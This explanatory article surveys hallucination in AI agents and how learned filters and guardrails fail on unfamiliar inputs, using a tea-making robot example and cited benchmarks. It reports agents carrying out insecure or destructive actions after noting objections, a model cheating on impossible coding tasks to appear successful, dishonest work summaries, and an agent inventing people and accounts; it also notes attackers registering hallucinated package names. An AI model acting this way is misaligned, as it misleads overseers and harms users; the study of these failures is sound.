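# Hallucination and out-of-distribution failure in the learned filters of AI agents

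## What a learned filter does in an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps. At each step, it takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result in the next choice. In many agents, one trained model, the generator, proposes goals, subgoals, plans or actions, and a second, the learned filter, accepts, rejects or ranks them before the agent acts on any. The generator is often a large language model, which learned to produce text by predicting the next word across a huge body of writing. The filter can be another language model or a much smaller model.

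Agents need filters because generators hallucinate, meaning they produce output that looks plausible but is not supported by the facts, the instructions or the environment. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations more narrowly, as "plausible but false statements". The wider definition suits agents better, since a plan is neither true nor false but can still depend on an object that does not exist. Hallucination rates vary widely between systems. On *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of agents on real financial requests, at most 3.1% of responses contained a hallucinated claim in four set-ups, and at least 16.5% did in eight others. Without a filter, a planning agent accepts every proposed target, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

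### One decision, step by step

Take a household robot whose owner asks for a cup of tea. The camera shows a counter with an electric kettle, a steel mug and a microwave. From a description of the scene, the language model proposes three subgoals:

- boil water in the electric kettle
- fetch the teapot from the top shelf (the household owns no teapot)
- heat water in the steel mug in the microwave

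A second model scores each proposal. The robot drops any that score below a cutoff, picks the best of the rest, and sends it to the software that moves the arm. Then the camera shows what happened, and the cycle starts again. If no proposal reaches the cutoff, the robot can get more from the generator or switch to a fallback policy, the behaviour that takes over when the filter rejects the agent's own choice. In this case, the fallback might be to stand still and ask the owner.

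Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write this cycle as a set of functions. The agent cannot directly observe the true state of the world, s, so it keeps a running internal picture of it, the belief state b. It uses the belief and the user's goal g to produce a plan, p = Φ(b, g), then uses the belief and the plan to produce an action, a = E(b, p). Their loop has no separate filter, and adding one means inserting a score f(b, p) between Φ and E.

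The plan, the filter's score and the action all depend on the robot's belief b, but the result of the action depends on the actual state s. If the belief includes a teapot that isn't in the kitchen, the plan can look fine and pass the filter, and the error first shows when the gripper closes on nothing. A trajectory is the record of every observation and action from the request to the end of the task, and many filters learn from trajectories.

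### Kinds of filter

The word "filter" covers models with quite different training.

| Filter | What the score estimates | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility estimator | Whether the agent can reach a goal from its present state, and how soon | The agent's own movements, paired with goals it did or did not reach |
| Reward model | How highly a person would rate a proposal | People's ratings, or their choices between two outputs |
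| Value model | How much reward will follow from a state or action | The rewards that came later in past trajectories |
| Language-model judge | Whether a proposal meets criteria written in a prompt | General text, and sometimes graded examples |
| Guardrail classifier | Whether an input, output or action falls in a forbidden category | Examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe |
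| Safety value function | Whether the agent can still avoid a failure from its present state | Real or simulated trajectories with the failures marked |

A guardrail is any filter around a language model or agent that blocks or corrects unsafe inputs, outputs or actions, so a judge can be a guardrail too. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) adds a feasibility estimator, the least familiar of these filters, to several existing planning agents. The estimator trains on the agent's interactions with its environment and on the targets that the generator produces, and neither the agent nor the generator has to change.

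The training data determine what a filter's score means. A language-model judge may have been trained on descriptions of many kitchens but have no feedback from the one where the robot works. A feasibility estimator trained in that kitchen has plenty of data on what the robot's arm can lift but none on what the owner would object to.

### Infeasible goals and unsafe goals

Two of the robot's proposals are bad, for unrelated reasons. The teapot is an infeasible goal because the robot cannot achieve it from its present state. The robot can easily put the steel mug in the microwave, but that goal is unsafe because it may cause sparks or a fire.

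A filter that catches infeasible actions may miss unsafe ones, and vice versa. A good feasibility estimator gives the steel mug a high score because the robot can easily pick up a mug and close a door. A guardrail classifier trained on household hazards passes the teapot because fetching a teapot is harmless. The two problems sometimes overlap. A robot that keeps reaching to the back of a high shelf for a missing object may knock down other things.

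Let D be the number of steps an agent needs to reach goal g from state s while following policy π, a rule for choosing actions. Zhao and colleagues count g as feasible within τ steps if P(D ≤ τ) > 0. Feasibility therefore depends on the policy. A goal is infeasible in the strict sense only if the probability of ever reaching it is zero under every policy. A filter that learns from one agent's attempts measures only what that agent can do with its present skills, so a clumsy robot's filter may reject the goal of lifting a cup that a better robot could lift.

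Feasibility also depends on the starting state. Zhao and colleagues distinguish targets that could never exist in the environment from targets that could exist but can't be reached from the current state. An unopened tea bag is a sensible goal until the robot has torn open the last one. A filter that checks only whether a proposal describes a possible state of the kitchen will still accept that goal afterward.

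### What each outcome costs

The filter is correct when it passes the kettle and when it blocks the mug or the teapot. If it passes the kettle, the robot makes tea, delayed only by the time the filter took. If it blocks the mug or the teapot, the robot has wasted the computing used to generate and reject a useless proposal, and is left with any downsides of the fallback policy.

False acceptance means passing a proposal the filter should have rejected. Accepting an infeasible goal usually wastes time, but accepting an unsafe one leads to harm the robot may be unable to undo.

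False rejection means blocking a proposal the filter should have passed. It can add risk as well as leave the task undone. The agent still has a task to finish, and Zhao and colleagues note that a planner which wrongly discards a reachable target may turn to a riskier alternative. For example, if the filter blocks the kettle, an agent making tea may use the microwave instead.

False rejections can also outnumber correct ones when unsafe proposals are rare. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is unsafe, and a filter blocks 95% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it blocks 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and 495 safe ones. About five in six of the proposals it blocks are safe, and an owner who sees that may well switch the filter off.

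The right cutoff depends on how bad a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection. If q is the probability that a proposal is bad, accepting it has an expected loss of q times the loss from a false acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − q) times the loss from a false rejection. If a fire is 99 times as bad as a missed cup of tea, the robot should reject any proposal with more than a 1% chance of being bad, though the reliability of this rule depends on how accurately q is estimated.

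### Confidence, and inputs unlike the training data

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

A filter needs discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their scores, as well as calibration. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) separate the two in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so as a filter it would pass every answer or none.

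One simulation measured the effect of weak discrimination in a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing the errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. The simulated model had an AUROC of 0.71, which is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. At 0.85, the top of the range found in the literature for realistic factual questions, about 28% of the correct answers were still discarded. These figures are for question answering, and a filter for robot subgoals might do better or worse, but the same trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections applies.

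Low confidence can have two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, the robot has no record of what is in the cupboard but could find out by looking. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the situation itself, such as whether a wet cup slips this time. The robot should look first in the cupboard case and use a tray in the cup case, but a single score between 0 and 1 does not show which kind of uncertainty it faces. In both cases, the robot can also abstain (decline to answer or act because its confidence is too low).

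An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data a model was trained on. For example, an induction hob is OOD for a filter trained only on kitchens with gas hobs, but it can be in-distribution for the generator if the generator's training data included induction hobs. Hallucinated proposals are a special case of OOD input when the filter was trained only on goals the agent reached, because its training data then contains no examples of the unreachable goals it is meant to reject.

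### Why language models hallucinate

The best-known account is by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and it has two halves. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They show that errors follow even from error-free data. Their argument turns the generator into a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors, and test this on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Then

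generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that one cutoff, which pretraining tends to make small. Spelling has patterns, so misclassification is low and so is the bound. Birthdays have none, and each has 364 wrong dates to one right one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

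The paper's second half explains why later training fails to remove hallucination. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose and tune models by these scores.

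*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, adds an experiment with a simple safeguard: each of four frontier models answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard cut errors, but under ordinary scoring it also cut accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and the safeguard followed it, all four models scored higher with the safeguard than without.

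*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* on the grounds that a language model only ever generates text, so it can only guess, and incentives change only the style. That seems too strong, since the models in the Nature experiment abstained more often as the stated reward for abstaining rose. Yona and colleagues have a better objection, that rewarding abstention helps only as far as a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

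Direct evidence that training incentives cause fabrication is mixed. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) to 56.7% after it. But the increase was not concentrated on the questions where it should have been if incentives were the cause, and ordinary instruction-following could also explain the rise. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven".

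Changing the reward during training can make a model abstain too much. *TruthRL* (2025) replaces the right-or-wrong reward with a three-way one, in which abstaining scores 0 and hallucinating −1, so that training no longer treats the two alike. *KARL* (2026) finds that with a fixed reward of this kind, a model can stop attempting answers before it has found the correct ones. Early in training, many batches of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions, and abstaining scores highest in every such batch. A kitchen robot trained this way could learn to turn down every request. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that a similar collapse occurs under stated conditions, but acknowledges that TruthRL avoided one, plausibly because of its training data.

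The theory also fits agents less well than it fits chatbots. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, from 2024, a fact is whatever the distribution of training documents contains. "The teapot is on the top shelf" is true of many kitchens, but no corpus would reveal that it is false of the agent's kitchen.

### Which model is wrong

If the generator wrongly proposes the teapot, the filter can block it. The filter can also make its own mistakes, such as rejecting a good plan because its training data didn't include this type of kettle. Both can also make the same mistake. If they work from a scene description that wrongly mentions a teapot, the generator can propose it and the filter can pass it.

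Testing the generator and the filter separately does not reveal this last case. Suppose 10% of the generator's proposals are bad, and in testing the filter passed 10% of bad proposals. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about 1% of all proposals are bad ones that get through. But if the two models learned from the same text, the filter's pass rate on this generator's own bad proposals could be much higher, and at the extreme the whole 10% gets through. Kalai and colleagues trace errors in generating and errors in classifying to the same statistical causes, so where the data hold no pattern that separates true from false, a filter with the same data has no more to go on than the generator. It needs evidence the generator lacked, such as a camera image of the open cupboard. A second language model reading the same description of the kitchen would usually not provide such evidence.

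## How hallucinations become goals that an agent pursues

When an agent hallucinates, it can adopt the false statement as a goal and may take many steps toward it before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's false statement appears in an answer that a person can check.

Lin and colleagues sort these errors by the stage where they occur. They split the planning function Φ into three steps. First, the agent uses its initial belief b₀ and the stated goal g to infer the user's intention, I = Understand(b₀, g). Then it divides that intention into smaller ones, I₀, I₁ and so on. Finally, it turns each into a concrete plan, pₜ = Plan(bₜ, Iₜ). Each step takes the previous output as given, so a misreading at the start affects everything the agent does afterward.

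### Routes from a false output to a goal

An agent can misread a goal because the request was vague or the model lost track of part of a long instruction. It can split the goal badly by omitting a necessary subgoal, adding an irrelevant one or putting them in the wrong order. It can also plan with objects that aren't there or abilities it doesn't have. Reinforcement-learning planners make a similar error when a learned generator proposes target states that don't exist in the environment.

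Errors can also enter after planning. The agent may call a tool (outside software such as a calendar or a search engine) that does not exist, or make up settings for a real one. It may misread its sensors or rely on a false memory. In Lin and colleagues' equations, the agent writes each new observation into memory, then forms its next belief from both the observation and the memory. A misread camera image therefore affects the next plan both as an observation and as a memory. A clearer image later may not help much if the old mistake is still in memory.

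The tea-making robot could go wrong at any of these points, and each error calls for a different check.

| Where the error enters | Example | What a filter would need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | The owner wants tea for four guests and the robot makes one cup | The original request, and perhaps an answer from the owner |
| Splitting the goal | The robot switches on the kettle before filling it | The whole sequence of subgoals |
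| Planning | The robot sets out to fetch a teapot that does not exist | A current view of the kitchen |
| Using a tool | The robot calls a tea timer that nobody installed | The list of installed tools |
| Reading the result | The robot mistakes steam from the dishwasher for a boiling kettle | A second sensor |
| Remembering | The robot's notes wrongly record that the kettle is full | A record that the robot did not write |

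Misread requests are especially hard for the filters described so far to catch. If the robot makes one cup instead of four, every subgoal is feasible and harmless, so a feasibility estimator and a guardrail classifier would both accept them all.

### Goals that depend on missing objects

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, measured how often language models plan with objects that are not there. They gave each model a household task and a text description of the scene, and asked for goals in a formal notation that the rest of a robot's software could act on. They then altered the tasks in four ways, which produced 2,574 test cases:

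- **Distractor injection:** the instructions mention an irrelevant object that is not in the scene, such as a printer to avoid while shelving books.
- **Object removal:** the scene lacks something the task requires.
- **Synonym substitution:** the scene description uses another name for an object, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- **Scene contradiction:** the scene comes from an unrelated task, so nothing the robot needs is there.

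After a removal or a contradiction, the model should produce no plan. The table gives results for six of the twelve models in VirtualHome, one of two simulated environments. Each figure is the share of objects named in a model's goals that were not in the scene.

| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
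| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The larger models mostly ignored distractors, but size helped much less when the task was impossible. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did about as badly in contradictory scenes as the 8-billion-parameter one. The synonym figures probably overstate the problem, since a model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has identified the right object. However, software that looks up objects by name would still fail.

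Rates were generally lower in the other environment, BEHAVIOR, where the tasks are mostly direct instructions to move one object somewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash named no missing objects in BEHAVIOR's contradictory scenes, but Gemma 2 9B, a small model, had a rate of 73.1%.

When both the washing machine and the soap were missing from a laundry task, models tended to put the washing machine back into the plan but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward things that commonly occur together. If that is right, a generator is most likely to invent the most typical objects, which would also look most plausible to a filter trained on similar text.

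When a filter rejects a proposal, the generator often has to produce another, so it matters whether feedback works. On three of the smaller models, Chakraborty and colleagues tested both general guidance and feedback that named the hallucinated objects. When the feedback named the objects, the hallucination rate in contradictory scenes fell from 38.5% to 17.2% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 52.6% to 38.2% for Gemma 2 9B. A robot told that there is no teapot could therefore still propose to fetch it. The study tested only written goals, so it does not show how often a robot would have acted on them.

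### Misread screens and invented answers

Agents that use websites and office software invent buttons and form fields in much the same way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, count an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to one of three things:

- the task instructions, as when an agent acts on a wish the user never expressed
- the interaction history, as when it repeats a step it has already completed
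- the current observation, as when it clicks a button that is not on the page

Zhang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than Lin and colleagues, whose definition also covers plans with flawed logic. If an agent opens the wrong page because it doesn't know how the software works, it has made an error, but Zhang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination.

Hallucinations are hard to reproduce because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for steps where a known trigger had appeared, such as an impossible goal or a click that had no effect. They saved the agent's full input at each of these steps and used a language model to write variations. Each model under test then received the same saved situation and chose the next action. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the action faithful, hallucinated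 or incomplete. An action counts as incomplete if, for example, the agent keeps searching for a missing field without reporting that the task is impossible.

Among the models that completed the whole test, hallucination rates ran from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Unachievable goals were harder, with rates from 41.2% to 65.0%. Pop-up distractions caused few problems, with rates no higher than 15.0%.

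Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose moments that tend to cause hallucinations, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Small differences between models are also hard to trust, because the judge's labels matched human labels on only 75.6% of a 160-case sample.

In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated company had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed on the screen. The agent misread the screen, carried on as if the click had worked, and sent Mark's password to Mike. A filter that checked only the plan, "send Mark his password", would have allowed the message. To catch the error, a filter would have had to compare the name in the plan with the name on the screen.

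In another case, a colleague asked the agent which department had organised a meeting. The agent had no way of knowing. DeepSeek's chat model answered that it was Engineering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped and asked the user.

### False memories in a working shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* documents similar errors outside a simulation. In 2025, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. The full history was too long for the model to process at once, so the agent kept notes.

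For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. The goal of collecting money was sensible, but no payment to that account could have reached the shop.

On March 31, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that ran the experiment with Anthropic. No such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius wrote that it might look for other restocking services. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

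The episode ended with another hallucination. Claudius's notes described a meeting with the security team that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it stopped. Someone checking only Claudius's actions would have been reassured because it was behaving normally again, but its notes still held a false account of why.

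The December follow-up to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and a kind of learned filter. The filter was another agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as the shop's chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. It approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Neither agent objected to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids, until an employee intervened.

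Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, so the ratio is not a false-acceptance rate. But Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Anthropic had more success with a fixed procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer. These checks brought in evidence from outside the model.

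### Tools that do not exist

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes it invent more tools. The researchers wrote requests that each required a specific tool from a set of 296, then withheld that tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both was to admit that the task was impossible.

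They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to use tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One copy had to write out its reasoning before each action and another did not. The data, the reward and the other settings were the same.

| Training | Hallucination rate, no tool | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
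| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| With written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training the model only on mathematics problems also increased hallucination, so practice with tools cannot be the whole explanation. The model had not simply stopped following instructions either, since its score on a standard instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

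The copy that reasoned also learned far more about using tools, as its score in the table shows, so the extra hallucination may instead come from having learned to expect that a tool will always be available. A fairer comparison would match the two copies on their scores.

Results from other models are mixed. With no tools available, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its hallucination rate only from 5.1% to 8.8%. In HEAL, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's hallucination rate in contradictory scenes from 18.4% to 36.0%, but cut its errors with synonyms from 12.7% to 5.7%. Training for reasoning can increase hallucination, especially when the task is impossible, but the size of the effect varies a lot.

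Yin and colleagues also tried two remedies on the model with the 90.2% rate. Instructing it to use only the tools provided lowered the rate to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its score on ordinary tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. They conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful, but two remedies tested on one small model are limited evidence for such a general claim.

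Ordinary software can block a call to a tool that doesn't exist by checking the name against a list. An invented result is harder to handle when the model writes it down without making a call, because a filter that checks only actions has nothing to reject. The false result can then shape the agent's next plan.

### Software packages that do not exist

Coding agents have a similar problem with packages, which are reusable code that programmers download by name from a public registry. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails, but an attacker can register that name and upload malicious code under it. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how an agent that installs such a package may run the attacker's code on its own machine without human involvement.

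Installing the invented package is an infeasible goal until someone registers the name, and then it becomes an unsafe one. A filter that checks only whether a package exists would correctly reject it at first but wrongly accept it after registration.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. An earlier study with the same questions had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open model in the new test, and its rate was 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed, while the best models have barely improved.

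The five models came from four companies, yet all of them invented the same 104 names. A second model would be a poor check on those names if it rated them as plausible as the first did. In the 2024 study, though, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model, so a second model might catch many of those.

Attackers do not seem to exploit most of these names. About 1% of them were registered within six months. The models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and malware appeared under one invented name after Churilov's test.

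Detecting invented packages is prone to error. Churilov first counted 127 shared names, but 26 of them came from correct code in which a package's internal name differed from its registry name. A filter with the same flaw would have blocked working code.

Hallucination rates also depend on the wording of the request. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates natural hallucinations, where the model makes up the false name, from induced ones, where the user's request already contains it. Induced ones are much harder to avoid. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated one nonexistent package as real when asked for help with it, and one of them added installation instructions and a security tip. Even without such a prompt, eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended.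 That study counted recommendations, while Churilov counted installation commands and imports in code, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

### Pursuing a goal despite the facts

Some agents go wrong even though they have the relevant facts. In one HEAL test, a model asked to pick up a cat correctly reported that there was no cat, then made picking up some clothes its goal. Another, asked to turn on a missing washing machine, turned on the shower. Both plans used only real objects, so a filter that checks for hallucinated objects would have passed them.

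Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call this tendency blind goal-directedness: an agent pursues what the user asked for regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, with 30 for each of three patterns:

- **Lack of contextual reasoning:** a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context. For example, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file, and the file contains a threat.
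- **Assumptions under ambiguity:** the agent has to guess at something important. One folder contains two scripts, and an agent that picks by name may run the one that deletes every file.
- **Contradictory or infeasible goals:** the user asks for something that defeats its own purpose or cannot be done, such as turning off a firewall to improve security.

Across nine models, agents showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out fully in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind intentions, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 95.5%. Tasks with contradictory or infeasible goals produced blind intentions most often (87.4%) but completed ones least often (28.9%), partly because nearly half of those tasks were impossible.

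Low completion rates made the small models look safer than they were. Llama 3.2 11B finished only 17.7% of the undesired tasks but set out to do 88.8% of them, so a more capable version with the same tendencies would cause more harm.

The 80.8% average does not estimate how often agents show this behaviour in everyday work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably brought it out. The average also includes some hallucination, since agents in the ambiguous tasks sometimes invented email addresses or transfer amounts. The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with human reviewers on 93.75% of labels in a sample of 48 trajectories.

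In the clearest cases of blind pursuit, the agent wrote down the objection itself. One user asked an agent running o4-mini to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. The agent noted that this was insecure, recommended a stricter setting, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition was unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk but went ahead because the user had requested it. In some runs of that task, agents turned to low-level disk commands after the first attempt failed and left the computer unable to start.

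Prompting helped most models, sometimes a lot. Shayegani and colleagues told agents to consider safety and feasibility, and to pause before each step and reflect on whether to continue. Blind intentions fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Other models improved less, and Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse.

Blind pursuit and hallucination call for different remedies. Better cameras or a search tool can correct a false belief, but they do little for an agent that already knows the disk is too small. In that case, the filter has to be able to stop the action. Letting the filter read the agent's reasoning may help, since the reasoning sometimes contains the objection, though in other BLIND-ACT runs the agent wrote only about where to click.

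### Rates in 2026 models

Most of these agent tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models do better on several related measures. The figures come mainly from system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on two sets of 500 requests that it could not properly fulfil. Requests in one set needed tools the model did not have, and those in the other referred to missing attachments or had blanks where information should have been. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the model's system card, gives a non-hallucination rate of 84.8%, which means the model invented a tool or input in roughly one response in seven.

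Anthropic also gave the model coding problems that had no legitimate solution. According to *Section 4a* of the same guide, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% with the same instruction. This is closer to blind pursuit than to hallucination, because the model finds a way to appear successful instead of reporting that the task is impossible.

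Agents' reports of finished work have improved more. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This matters for planning too, because when an agent falsely reports that a test passed, the next step relies on that false result. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

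Failures still occur in real use. Anthropic analyzed 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5 and found six recurring patterns of failure (*Mythos 5 Failure Log*, 2026). In some, the model presented guesses as facts or skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

More knowledge does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. *Behold Mythos!* reports that on AA-Omniscience, a question-answering test that does not involve agents, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but 15th for how rarely it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined.

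OpenAI's evidence is harder to assess. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives barely any detail about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

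## How filters misjudge inputs unlike their training data

A learned filter is also a trained model, so it can be confidently wrong for reasons unrelated to the generator. This happens most often when an input is unlike the filter's training data. The main causes appear even in a classifier small enough to work through by hand.

### A filter for mugs

Suppose the tea-making robot has a filter that decides which containers can go in the microwave. It uses only two measurements, shininess s (from 0 to 1) and mass m (in kilograms). The training set has ceramic mugs with a shininess of about 0.2 and steel mugs with a shininess of about 0.8, all weighing about 0.3 kg. Training produces the score

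z = 10(s − 0.5) + b(m − 0.3)

and the filter converts it to a probability, P(unsafe) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Ceramic mugs get about 5% and steel mugs about 95%, so the filter classifies the whole training set correctly.

The training set can't determine the value of b, because m − 0.3 is close to zero for every mug in it. A dull cast-iron pot with a shininess of 0.3 and a mass of 2.3 kg gets a score of −2 + 2b. If b is 3, P(unsafe) is 98%. If b is −3, it is 0.03%. The two versions agree on every mug but give opposite answers for the pot, both with high confidence. The formula turns distance from the boundary into confidence, so a filter's confidence can rise as inputs get further from its training data. Many training methods favour small weights, which would put b near zero, but P(unsafe) for the pot would then be about 12%, and the pot would still pass at a 50% cutoff.

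A dull enamelled steel mug causes a different error. It has a shininess of 0.1 and an ordinary mass, so the filter gives it a P(unsafe) of 2%. Metal causes the sparks, but all the metal in the training set was shiny, so the filter learned to rely on shininess. This is a shortcut, a feature that matched the right answer in training but may not match it elsewhere. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might flag the pot but would probably miss this mug, since both its measurements look normal.

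The third cause is the encoder, the part of a model that turns raw input into the numbers the classifier uses. The encoder in this example keeps only shininess and mass, so a dull steel mug and a ceramic mug can get the same numbers. No boundary can separate them then, and adding dull steel mugs to the training set would not help unless the robot also had something like a metal detector. Encoders in large models keep thousands of numbers, but they can still lose a difference the classifier needs.

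### What can change

Sometimes only the inputs change. If the robot gets a new camera that makes everything look duller, the hazards in the kitchen stay the same, but the filter's measurements of them become inaccurate.

A new kind of hazard is harder to deal with. If a robot's owner buys a pressure cooker, the robot's filter may have no training examples of what happens when someone opens the lid too early, even if the robot has perfect images of the cooker. Somebody has to label new examples or write a new rule.

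A filter can also become out of date when the agent's behaviour changes. A filter that learned from a clumsy robot's attempts may keep rejecting heavy pots after the robot has learned to carry them. A more capable robot also attempts longer plans and reaches situations missing from the filter's training data. Moving the robot from making tea to frying food has a similar effect. These shifts are easy to miss because nobody has changed the filter or the kitchen.

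People can also make inputs unfamiliar on purpose to get harmful requests past a filter.

### Chat guardrails on agent trajectories

Many guardrail models were trained on single prompts or short chats. *AgentDoG* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) tested them on very different inputs, whole agent trajectories that include tool calls and their results. The models had to classify each trajectory as safe or unsafe. A trajectory counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the agent's last message looks harmless.

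The evaluation used three benchmarks. R-Judge and ASSE-Safety contain agent records of about five turns each. The first release of ATBench contained 500 synthetic trajectories with an average of nine turns, and half of the trajectories were unsafe. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe trajectories that each model caught.

| Model | Type | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
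| ShieldGemma 27B | Chat guardrail | 1.0% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | Chat guardrail | 5.5% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat guardrail | 46.4% | 24.7% | 6.8% |
| ShieldAgent | Agent guardrail | 98.7% | 90.5% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 97.0% | 74.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 95.3% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | General model | 62.4% | 33.1% | 52.8% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Qwen3 4B after training on trajectories | 98.0% | 77.3% | 95.6% |

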